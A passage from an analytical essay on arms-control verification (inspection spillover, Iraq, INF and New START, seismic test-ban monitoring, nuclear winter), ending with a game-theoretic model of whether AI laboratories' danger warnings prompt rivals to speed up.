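Weak states have a simpler reason to refuse inspection, which is that doubt about whether they are armed can protect them. Suppose a big power gains 4 by attacking an unarmed small power and loses 6 by attacking an armed one. It will attack only if it puts the chance that the small power is armed below 40%. If it puts the chance at 50%, even an unarmed small power is safe as long as nobody inspects it. Sobel modelled this kind of protection in 1992 and found that strong countries dislike the doubt because it stops them from taking advantage of weak ones.

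The unravelling argument suggests that such doubt shouldn't last, because armed states would prove that they were armed and everyone would conclude that the rest were not. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, explain why a small power with weapons might stay silent too. Inspectors can verify that it has weapons, but not what it intends to do with them. If it reveals them, the big power may attack because it concludes that the small power would pass them to terrorists. Their model always has one equilibrium in which the small power's weapons stay secret and another in which everyone learns about them.

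Secrecy can also reduce the number of weapons. In a simplified version of the model, suppose weapons cost the small power 1 and reduce its losses in an attack from 10 to 5. If inspectors always reveal the truth, and weapons deter the big power, the small power will always arm, because otherwise it would be attacked and lose 10. If nobody inspects, the two sides are in a similar position to the laboratories in the checking game. The small power arms 40% of the time, which makes the big power indifferent between attacking and holding back. The big power attacks 20% of the time, which makes the small power indifferent between arming and not.

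The big power is better off without inspections here, because it faces fewer weapons. The small power is worse off, losing 2 on average instead of 1, because the big power sometimes attacks it by mistake. With other numbers, both can gain from secrecy. Baliga and Sjöström also find that a big power that has already decided whether to attack never gains from inspections, because they wouldn't change what it did but would give the small power more reason to arm.

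The inspections in this model are perfectly accurate and cost almost nothing. They do harm only because the big power can't promise not to attack if it finds the small power unarmed.

### What inspectors must detect and what they expose

The same kind of broken promise is central to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), in which Coe and Vaynman ask why states spend so much on weapons, about $2.7 trillion in 2016, when they could save money by agreeing to limits. Each side's fear that the other will cheat is the usual answer, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a state that wants to prove it isn't cheating can open its territory to inspectors.

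In their model, one state could arm and another watches it. Suppose the first state has agreed not to build a certain weapon. A secret program would cost it 4 a year and have a 20% chance each year of producing the weapon, which would be worth 100, so a year of cheating gains it 16 on average. But the agreement is worth 40 to the first state, and it would end if the other state caught the program or if the program succeeded, because a new weapon soon becomes known. If the other state has a 25% chance of catching an unfinished program, the agreement ends 40% of the time, for an average loss of 16. Monitoring has to be at least this good for the first state to keep its word.

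The inspecting state also has to prefer the agreement to an attack that uses what its inspectors learn. Suppose the agreement is worth 50 to it and an attack without inspectors' information would be worth 40. Inspectors may find out where the first state keeps its missiles or how it guards its leaders, which would make an attack more valuable. The table uses invented numbers to show how the two requirements interact.

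| Access | Chance of catching an unfinished program | Average loss from cheating | Value of an attack if few other secrets are nearby | Value of an attack if many are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies only | 10% | 11 | 40 | 40 |
| Visits to listed sites | 30% | 18 | 43 | 52 |
| Visits to any site at any time | 80% | 34 | 55 | 70 |

Satellites and spies aren't enough here, because a state that cheats gains 16 and loses only 11. Visits to listed sites would work if there were few other secrets nearby. If there were many, the inspecting state would do better to attack than to keep the agreement, so the other state wouldn't let its inspectors in. Visits to any site at any time expose too much in either case.

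Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. The problem is spillover, which is whatever the evidence, or the access needed to check it, reveals beyond the claim itself. In their model, without spillover, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. With complete access, the inspecting state would see any cheating immediately and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Both states would save money until one cheated.

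The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors need more access to find them. It is also worse if the inspected sites hold other secrets. Verifying a ban on producing nuclear material requires visits to a few large plants, but verifying a ban on turning that material into bombs might require visits to many military bases, where inspectors would see much else.

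### Iraq's palaces

After the Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States invaded in 2003, largely to end programs that no longer existed.

The United States had little hope of learning the truth from a distance. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before the war and most of its biological program for years afterwards, and inspectors discovered them only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors therefore needed access to any building where Iraq might hide weapons, including Saddam's palaces. They also had to investigate the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons and protecting Saddam.

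At the same time, the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, who draw heavily on a 2018 study by Gregory Koblentz, write that the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

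American officials mostly took Iraq's refusals as a sign that it had weapons to hide, much as a buyer assumes the worst about a dealer who won't show an inspection report. That conclusion is sound only if an innocent party would lose nothing by disclosing, but disclosure could have gotten Saddam killed even if Iraq had no weapons.

Baliga and Sjöström give a different explanation, which they call "deterrence by doubt". They cite a 2006 study which found that Saddam rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt about Iraq's weapons, because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Many analysts believed he mainly wanted to deter Iran, but according to Coe and Vaynman, Koblentz found no evidence for this and plenty against it. The pattern of obstruction is also more consistent with Koblentz's view. If Saddam had only wanted to look armed, he could have blocked inspectors anywhere,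 but almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sensitive places such as the palaces and the Special Security Office. This isn't conclusive, since these were also good places to hide weapons, and Saddam may have had both motives.

Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that the war wouldn't have happened without the trade-off, because Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections. That may be too strong, since the United States had been trying to remove Saddam for years and might have invaded for other reasons.

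### Warships, armies and an empty cupboard

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their large warships but not their armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to how easily each side could watch the others. A battleship took years to build, usually where spies and journalists could see it. The British Admiralty considered inspections "clearly unnecessary" for counting ships. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore included no inspections, and they held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s.

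Armies and air forces were harder to count. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with this, and British and French officials thought they had done so in Germany, where the victors imposed inspections after the First World War. But Britain refused to accept inspectors itself. Its military stocks had fallen dangerously low, and the navy minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain was hiding its weakness from France as well as from possible enemies, because it had promised in the Treaty of Locarno to help defend France, and the French would stop relying on that promise if they saw how weak Britain was. The United States similarly worried that Japan might use inspections to learn about American defences in the Philippines.

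A rival explanation is that states wanted to limit weapons suited to attack and keep those suited to defence. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman tested this against conference transcripts and internal British and American discussions, and found little support for it. Governments argued about which weapons were offensive, but each tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive, and they never agreed on definitions. They also had a reason to limit defensive weapons, because that would have saved money too.

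The documents are better evidence for the trade-off than the pattern of treaties alone, because they show officials rejecting inspections for the reason the theory predicts. But the documents can't show that limits on armies would have succeeded if inspections had been harmless. France wanted Germany to remain the weaker power, and Germany might have refused such terms no matter how the inspections worked.

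### Counting missiles from space

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both worried about what inspectors would see. A 1951 CIA report noted that freer inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. The Soviet Union generally saw inspections as spying and refused them.

Soviet missile claims in 1959 fed American fears of a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles. As long as outsiders could not count the missiles, the Soviet Union gained by exaggerating and would have lost by letting in inspectors, who would have seen how few it had. By 1961 the United States could check the claims by satellite without Soviet permission, which ended the exaggeration.

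Satellite photographs can also help an enemy choose targets. But as Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out, a treaty that relies on them adds no risk, because the satellites would take the same photographs anyway.

Coe and Vaynman cite satellites to explain why the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but signed SALT I, the first agreement from their Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in 1972. The American freeze proposal called for extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided they didn't want Soviet inspectors in their own factories either. SALT I relied on satellites and limited missile silos and submarines, which satellites could count, rather than the missiles themselves.

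Satellites can't be the whole explanation, though, because they had already helped to end the missile gap three years before the freeze proposal failed. Satellites had improved by the early 1970s, but the rockets had changed too. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so photographs often couldn't distinguish them. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, and space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Soviet Union also had fewer weapons than the United States in 1964, and a freeze would have kept it permanently behind. The comparison supports the idea that states sign agreements they can check alone, but it doesn't isolate the effect of satellites.

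### Showing inspectors only what they need

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles were small and their launchers could move at night, so satellites couldn't reliably track them. In the first round of talks, in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting any missile-related facility at any time.

As agreement came closer, American officials began to consider what Soviet inspectors would see in the United States, such as stealth technology and advanced radar. They nicknamed their own plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into places as irrelevant as a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended no inspections.

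The Soviet position was changing as well. At a 1986 Politburo meeting, the head of the general staff warned that inspectors in Europe would see how weak and disorganized the Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. They had come to believe that the generals wanted secrecy mostly to hide their own failings, and that inspections would embarrass the military without helping the United States win a war. By 1987 the Soviet Union was offering more access to missile factories than the United States wanted to allow.

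The negotiators still had to deal with a Soviet factory that had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and would go on making the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles looked alike from the outside and had identical first stages. If inspectors had opened every missile that left the factory, they would have caught any SS-20s but also learned a lot about the SS-25. American engineers instead designed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage, where the missiles differed, without anyone opening the container. Soviet officials later complained that the images were several centimetres larger than the rules allowed, so they evidently took the limits seriously.

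Inspectors also had a radiation detector. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, explain that the SS-20 and SS-25 carried different arrangements of warheads, which gave off different patterns of neutrons. Inspectors could use the detector to tell the missiles apart by these patterns with little disruption.

A device like this works only if the inspected state is sure that it isn't secretly recording anything else, so the inspecting state may have to explain the technology. American experts had to explain the scanner's technical details to their Soviet counterparts. Vaynman notes that this can be a problem if the inspecting state's best sensors are secret. Inspection teams on both sides routinely included intelligence staff, so each side had to assume that the other's inspectors would learn whatever they could.

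New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, combined several kinds of checks. Satellites watched bases and silos, and each side agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites. Twice a year, the two governments exchanged data on the numbers and locations of their weapons. Each could also make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year to test whether the data were right. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, but the host could cover the warheads to hide their design. Because the host couldn't predict which missile the inspectors would choose, a few inspections could make it risky to lie about many missiles.

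All of these methods leave some uncertainty. American officials knew the Soviet Union could hide some violations under the INF rules. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a treaty can still work despite this, because inspections only have to catch enough cheating to deter it.

### What inspectors can safely look at

Two features of a technology largely determine how hard it is to inspect. The first is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which affects how much access inspectors need. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use it, which affects how many unrelated secrets that access exposes.

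| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: states could choose between satellites and inspections | Warships and aircraft: states relied on their own intelligence or kept inspections narrow |
| **Military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and most modern space weapons: states have agreed on almost nothing |

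Inspections can reveal more about a country when the technology being inspected has many uses. A plant that enriches uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb, so inspectors have to look closely, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. An inspector in a drone factory might learn about many other military and commercial products that use the same parts and methods.

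This pattern may have causes other than technology. States may have signed few agreements on drones and cyber weapons partly because they expect to gain by using them. A technology can also move from one group to another, as rockets did once missiles and space launchers began to look different.

### When rivals accept intrusive checks

A technology may be safe to inspect for years before two rivals agree to inspect it. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that when they agree depends partly on domestic politics. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, some with intrusive inspections and others with little more than self-reporting.

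A state that is 90% sure its rival would cheat probably won't bother to negotiate. If the rival then gets a new leader or faces unrest at home, the state may become less sure. It still doesn't trust its rival, but an agreement now has a reasonable chance of working, so it may take the risk if inspections are strict enough to protect it. Vaynman calls this "risking". When states that already expect each other to cooperate face the same kind of uncertainty, they "hedge" by putting an informal understanding into writing, usually with only light monitoring.

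The INF Treaty fits the first pattern. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the Soviet Union's new leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been trying to work out how Reagan's declining popularity and the Iran-Contra scandal would affect American policy. The two countries signed the treaty, with strict inspections, that December.

This explanation is hard to separate from Coe and Vaynman's. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power made American officials less certain about Soviet intentions and brought in leaders who cared less about the generals' secrets. Either change could have made inspections acceptable, and both happened at once. If Vaynman is right, though, rivals can negotiate inspections without trusting each other, as long as they have become less certain that the other side would cheat.

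American and Russian inspections stopped long before New START ended. Both sides paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without agreed limits on their strategic weapons for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026) discuss this in *(Just Like) New START is Over* and mention a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

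Kommersant reported that by August Russia had offered to keep the main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, and the two sides weren't talking (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September a Kremlin spokesman said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). In November the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026). The United States and Russia can still count each other's silos from space, but neither has a right to check how many warheads are on the missiles inside.

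## Dangers that each side could study alone: nuclear tests and nuclear winter

During the Cold War, each side could hide how many warheads its missiles carried, but both could study how strongly an underground explosion shakes the ground. American and Soviet scientists could each set off explosions, record them, and work out whether a distant station would mistake a secret nuclear test for an earthquake. In the 1980s they could also each use a climate model to estimate how much the smoke from burning cities would cool the Earth. The two governments failed to agree on a full test ban even though the evidence was improving. Their scientists did agree about nuclear winter within months, partly because they were using the same numbers.

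### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Tests in the air or the sea were easy to detect. A deeply buried test could be detected from a distance only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain the only method experts accepted at the time for telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the first wave to reach a distant station, the P-wave, should move the ground up everywhere. An earthquake should move it up at some stations and down at others. But the ground is never quite still, and a weak P-wave often emerges from the background so gradually that nobody can see which way the ground moved first.

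Scientists also had very little data. When experts from both sides met in Geneva in July 1958, there had been only one fully contained underground nuclear test, a small American one called Rainier. The experts recommended a worldwide network of 160 to 170 stations, which they thought could identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion (equal to 5,000 tons of TNT).

A few months later, American scientists said that new tests in Nevada had made them less confident. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that looked like 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Soviet delegates had disputed the American analysis at the time. They complained that the Americans had used the wrong model of seismometer, which was a quibble, but they also pointed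 out that some of the stations were at distances where the Earth's structure weakens seismic waves.

American physicists then showed that a cheater could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. One of them, Albert Latter, thought this could shrink the signal 300-fold, while an official panel thought a tenfold reduction in apparent size was more likely. Soviet scientists conceded that the theory was sound but doubted that anyone could make it work. It did prove difficult, and by 1965 the United States had spent more than $3.2 million on a cavity for one very small trial explosion without starting to dig it.

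The Soviet Union had useful evidence of its own, but the Americans didn't trust it. In March 1960 the Soviets set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported seismic waves as strong as those from a 5-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. This suggested that explosions in Soviet rock might be easier to detect than the Americans thought. Latter rejected the report because it lacked "confirmatory details". His doubt was reasonable, since the Soviet Union wanted monitoring to look easy, but the report was about right. The Americans learned much the same thing in December 1961, when their own 3-kiloton explosion in New Mexico produced stronger signals than a 5-kiloton one had in Nevada.

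The New Mexico test also gave the sceptics some support. Seismologists who didn't know about the explosion would have placed it about 130 kilometres underground, when it was at 350 metres, and dismissed it as an earthquake.

### Three inspections or seven

If instruments couldn't identify an event, inspectors could visit the site. In 1960 the United States wanted about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, and a chronology in Time records that the Soviet Union countered with three. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven. The Soviet Union had withdrawn its offer for a while because it thought inspectors would spy, but it was again offering two or three.

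Research helped to bring the American number down. American scientists had estimated from old records that the Soviet Union had 100 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75. Better data lowered the estimate to about 40, and by August 1962 they expected only 10 to 15 events of that size to remain unidentified.

But seismologists couldn't determine from their data how many of those events inspectors needed to visit. Suppose one of 12 unidentified events in a year is a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. With three visits, they have a 25% chance of finding the test. With seven, they have a 58% chance. If the government tests once a year for three years, the chance of finding at least one test rises to 58% with three visits a year and 93% with seven. Whether a 25% risk would deter a government depends on what it would gain from the test and what it would lose if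 caught.

In 1960 American officials had thought that inspecting 30% of unidentified events would be enough. For 10 to 15 events, that would have meant only three to five inspections. The comparison isn't exact, because by 1962 the United States also wanted to ban smaller tests, which a cheater could hide among the more numerous small earthquakes. Still, it suggests that the gap between the two sides was narrower than it looked.

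In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, President Kennedy's science adviser suggested accepting the Soviet limit of three inspections for the whole country and adding two for the Kuril Islands alone. About three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurils and Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. Wiesner thought this arrangement would deter cheating about as well as five inspections that could take place anywhere. But the treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in 1963 banned tests only in the air, in space and under water. It didn't cover underground tests or mention inspections.

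*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explains the dispute with an argument from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Scientists can measure what their instruments miss, but politicians have to decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. An opponent of a test ban could therefore treat any possible evasion as a reason to reject it, while a supporter could stress how hard the evasion would be, and both could cite real physics. American negotiators used both scientific and political arguments. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors* records their view that inspections were necessary for both reasons. Even if the Soviet Union had accepted seven inspections, the Senate might have rejected the treaty.

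Seismology improved soon afterwards, partly because the dispute had led the United States to spend far more on it. Researchers found in 1963 that earthquakes usually produce surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth, 5 to 10 times stronger than those from explosions of similar size. By the late 1960s, seismologists could use this difference to identify events as small as American negotiators had wanted in 1963. Richards and Zavales estimate that the network proposed in 1958 would have done about ten times better than that. But the negotiators couldn't have known this, and a ban would have prevented the later tests that proved it.

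### Agreeing on the measurements first

In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, mostly seismologists. Sweden had proposed it to make some progress while governments still disagreed about a ban on nuclear tests. The Group's job was to specify how an international monitoring system should work. It didn't have to decide whether to ban tests or how much monitoring was enough. In 1984, when the superpowers agreed on very little, its members unanimously adopted their third report to the Conference on Disarmament.

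*The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) traces the Group's progress from written reports to technical trials, the last of which began full-scale operation in 1995, during the negotiations for a comprehensive ban. Countries agreed on the text of that treaty in 1996, with a seismic network of 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. Daley cites the Group as evidence that rivals can test monitoring methods together before agreeing on a treaty, though its work took 20 years.

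Even with good seismic stations, the two superpowers could disagree about how large an explosion was, because explosions of the same size shake some kinds of rock more than others. A magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons at the Nevada test site but only about 2.5 kilotons at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. An American analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test of that magnitude would have overestimated its yield fourfold, and might have wrongly accused the Soviet Union of breaking a limit.

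In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Both sides could then use these measurements to check the readings they took from a distance. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) credits such work with helping to advance arms control agreements. The experiment required access to military sites, but one visit could make each side's monitoring more reliable for years.

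### How Soviet scientists confirmed nuclear winter

In December 1983 five American scientists, known by their initials as TTAPS, published a study of what smoke from a nuclear war would do to the climate. They estimated that in a 5,000-megaton war, smoke from burning cities would block most of the sunlight over much of the Northern Hemisphere, and that temperatures on land could fall by up to 30°C within weeks. They also found that as little as 100 megatons used on cities could cause severe cooling for a shorter time. Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes the fierce debate that followed among scientists and policymakers.

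Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, of the Soviet Academy of Sciences' Computing Center, had already seen early TTAPS results and published their own study that September. It predicted even colder weather. Soviet spokesmen said the two countries had reached the same conclusion independently.

Soviet research on nuclear winter drew on Western work, according to Goure (1986) in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*. The Soviet atmospheric model came from an American one of 1971, and the estimates of fires and smoke came from TTAPS and an earlier Western paper. Aleksandrov and Stenchikov also misread the TTAPS figure for the sunlight that smoke and dust would absorb or scatter. They treated it as the figure for absorption alone, which made absorption three times too high.

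Western scientists pointed out the mistake, but no Soviet publication corrected it until 1985. Stenchikov and an East German colleague then redid the calculation, this time also accounting for rain washing out some of the smoke. Average cooling over northern land in the first 20 days fell from 15°C to between 8 and 10°C, and temperatures recovered in 50 to 70 days instead of about a year. Soviet officials kept quoting the old figures.

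The CIA's secret assessment *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) called the Soviet work "more replication than verification", though a footnote adds that some Western scientists considered it original and independent. The American government had reason to belittle the Soviet research, and its Defense Nuclear Agency paid for Goure's report. But Aleksandrov acknowledged that the model was based on an American one.

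Each side accused the other of distorting the science. In May 1985 *Nuclear Winter*, an article in the American magazine *Reason*, called the prediction an example of the "political misuse of science", while Soviet writers said American doubters were serving the Pentagon. The Soviet Union did use nuclear winter as propaganda. Its scientists warned foreign audiences that even a small nuclear war could end life on Earth, but the Soviet press told readers at home much less about the danger, possibly because officials feared spreading panic.

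American scientists also revised the original estimates. Later models that included winds and oceans gave temperature drops of around 10°C instead of 30°C. In March 1986 the US General Accounting Office called the theory plausible in its report *Nuclear Winter*, but listed major uncertainties about the war, the fires and the climate models.

More recent work has made the effects look worse again. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, report that in modern models, the smoke stays in the upper atmosphere for years because sunlight heats it and makes it rise. They predict that 150 million tonnes of soot would cause freezing summers across much of the Northern Hemisphere. But they say scientists still need to study how much fuel cities contain, how urban fires spread, and how high the soot would rise. Robock and colleagues campaign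 for the abolition of nuclear weapons, so some readers may suspect them of choosing pessimistic assumptions. However, other groups have found similar results for a smaller war.

### What a second study adds

A second study adds most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. In the original example, laboratory B thought there was a 20% chance of danger, and a positive result from one experiment raised this to 69%. If another laboratory runs an equally reliable experiment with unrelated errors, a second positive result raises the estimate to 95%. If the other laboratory reuses the first experiment's data and repeats its errors, the estimate stays at 69%.

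The Soviet study tested one of TTAPS's assumptions but shared another. TTAPS had modelled a single column of air, so critics could object that winds and warm oceans would keep the land from freezing. The Soviet model included both, and the land still froze, although the absorption error makes this result less convincing. But the study couldn't show whether TTAPS had overestimated the smoke, because it used the same estimates. A laboratory that reruns a rival's AI experiment on its own models might likewise share the rival's assumptions.

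Soviet scientists might have been able to provide new evidence. Carl Sagan, one of the TTAPS scientists, asked them for data on dust from Soviet nuclear tests and smoke from large Soviet fires, but they didn't supply any. Mikhail Budyko, a Soviet climatologist, complained at a 1984 meeting in Moscow that there had been too much duplication. He suggested studying past climate changes and prehistoric extinctions instead.

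An announcement of danger is also less convincing if scientists can't publish results their government doesn't like. Suppose the second laboratory's experiment is independent, but its government makes it announce a danger in half the cases where it finds none. An announcement of danger then raises B's estimate from 69% to only 80%. If the government never lets the laboratory report a negative result, B learns nothing from the announcement.

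American scientists could contradict their government in public. After the Rainier test, the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear test programme, said that no station more than 400 kilometres away had detected it. Seismologists protested, and the commission changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres. Soviet scientists criticized each other's work on nuclear winter at meetings with Americans, but Goure found no sign of a similar public debate. Foreigners therefore couldn't learn much from the Soviet Union's official agreement with the TTAPS findings.

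A finding is more persuasive when it comes from people with no obvious reason to want it. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designed American nuclear weapons, also found in an internal 1983 study that a full-scale war could cool the continents by up to 30°C, according to a National Security Archive account republished by Portside (2024). This gave better evidence than the Soviet study did that American concern about nuclear winter wasn't just a product of the peace movement.

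### Whether leaders believed it

Nuclear winter gave each superpower a selfish reason to avoid nuclear war. A country that destroyed all its enemy's missiles in a surprise attack might still lose its own harvests. Each government could therefore use the research to decide what to do, even if it didn't trust the other to do the same.

President Reagan took the idea seriously enough to tell the New York Times in February 1985 that a nuclear winter was "possible", and the National Security Archive (2022) also quotes him as calling it "theoretically possible". Mikhail Gorbachev later said that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act. Robock and colleagues conclude that the research helped to end the arms race. It may have, but the evidence is thin. Gorbachev's comment appeared in print in 2000, long after the events, and he and Reagan had many other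 reasons to reduce their arsenals.

In 1984 American intelligence analysts didn't know what Soviet leaders privately believed about nuclear winter. They saw why the leaders might want an accurate answer, since winds would probably carry smoke from America and Europe to the Soviet Union faster than they would carry Soviet smoke to America. But the analysts expected no change in Soviet nuclear forces, because the science wasn't yet convincing and the United States wasn't changing its own forces in response to it.

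The CIA assessment suggested watching Soviet food stockpiles, because a move to store about a year's supply might mean that Soviet officials were starting to take nuclear winter seriously. Such stockpiles would have been expensive and of little use as propaganda, so they would have been better evidence of what the leaders believed than anything Soviet scientists said abroad.

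## Warnings that speed up a rival

An AI laboratory often discovers a danger by testing its own newest system, so rivals who see proof of the danger may also infer that the laboratory is ahead. By contrast, scientists published studies of nuclear winter without revealing anything about their own country's missiles.

In Ding's November 2026 model, this hint can make laboratory B speed up even though it believes laboratory A's warning. Ding isolates the effect by assuming that a warning proves the danger and shows nothing else about A's work.

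### The hint inside a warning

In the model, A tests its system and may find hard evidence of a dangerous capability. A also knows whether it is advanced, meaning it has reached a technical milestone but B could still catch up. B knows neither fact. A can publish a warning only if it has evidence, and it can also choose to stay silent. A warning leads outside defenders to act, for example by patching vulnerable software. B then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up, which Ding calls pursuit.

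In Ding's numerical example, 20% of laboratories find a danger. Dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so 70% of the laboratories that find one are advanced, compared with 10% of the rest. B gains 10 from speeding up if A is advanced and nothing if A isn't. B also loses 3 by speeding up if there is no danger and 6 if there is, because an accident would harm B too.

Before B hears anything, it puts the chance that A is advanced at 22%. By speeding up, B would gain 2.2 on average and lose 3.6, so it keeps to its plan. Suppose B then sees the evidence from a laboratory picked at random from those that found a danger. The loss from speeding up rises to 6, but the chance that A is advanced rises to 70%, which raises the average gain to 7. B speeds up, even though it now knows that doing so is more dangerous than it had thought.

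If dangers were no more common in advanced projects, a warning could only make B more cautious.

### Why advanced laboratories warn less often

Laboratories choose whether to warn, so B shouldn't treat a warning as random. In the example, a warning is worth 4 to A, including its own benefit from a lower risk of accidents and any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity. Preparing the warning, which may involve paying for outside validation or removing details that attackers could use, costs A between 0 and 12, with every value equally likely. When B speeds up, A loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it isn't, because an advanced laboratory also has a lead to lose.

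The table shows what 1,000 laboratories with evidence of a danger would do, depending on how often B speeds up after a warning. Of these laboratories, 700 are advanced.

| How often B speeds up | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Share of warnings from advanced laboratories | B's average gain from speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 233 | 100 | 70% | 1.0 |
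| 61% of the time | 127 | 85 | 60% | 0 |
| Always | 58 | 75 | 44% | −1.6 |

In equilibrium, B speeds up after 61% of warnings. If it never sped up, so many warnings would come from advanced laboratories that B would do better to speed up every time. But if it always sped up, most advanced laboratories would stay silent, and B would usually be speeding up to catch a laboratory that had no lead. At the equilibrium rate, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of a danger publish it, compared with 28% of other laboratories with such evidence. A laboratory that would have to spend 3 on its warning publishes if it isn't advanced and stays silent if it is, even though the evidence is the same.

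As in the checking game, B doesn't have to choose at random. Ding shows that the main results still hold if rivals face different costs of speeding up, so that some pursue after a warning and others don't.

### Rewards for warning, and when they backfire

A government that wants more warnings might pay for them. In Ding's model, a larger reward produces more warnings but also makes B more likely to speed up after each one. The reward draws in advanced laboratories that would otherwise stay silent, which makes pursuit more attractive to B. B then speeds up more often, deterring just enough advanced laboratories to bring their share of warnings back to 60%.

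Someone evaluating the reward could easily miss this, because the published warnings would still be accurate and come from the same mix of laboratories as before. Only B's behaviour would have changed. If rivals differ in their costs, the share of warnings from advanced laboratories does rise, but by less than it would if rivals didn't react.

Ding assumes that defenders who act on a warning cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and that B raises it by 4 if it responds by speeding up. A warning therefore does more good than harm only if B speeds up in response to fewer than 75% of warnings. The table applies Ding's formulas to 100,000 cases, in which there would be 3,600 accidents if nobody could warn.

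| Outside reward for a warning | Total value of a warning to A | Warnings | Warnings after which B speeds up | Change in accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 795 | 11% | −20 |
| 1.725 | 2.475 | 2,625 | 38% | −39 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 4,242 | 61% | −24 |
| 4.2 | 4.95 | 5,250 | 75% | 0 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 7,667 | 100% | +77 |

In the model, if there is no outside reward, any warning A chooses to give reduces the risk of an accident. A would lose 25 in an accident, so cutting the risk by 3 percentage points is worth 0.75 to A, and A gains nothing else from warning. A has to weigh that gain against the cost of preparing the warning, the extra accident risk from pursuit, and the loss of any lead. A will warn only if the gain is larger than all three combined, which requires the defenders to reduce the risk by more than pursuit raises it.

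A reward for warning removes this safeguard, because A may then warn even if doing so makes an accident more likely. Publicity has the same effect if A wins customers by sounding alarmed, as critics of "fear-based marketing" suspect. A's choice to warn then no longer shows that the warning made anyone safer. The safeguard also fails if a warning protects mainly A's own users while pursuit endangers other people, or if A overestimates what defenders can do.

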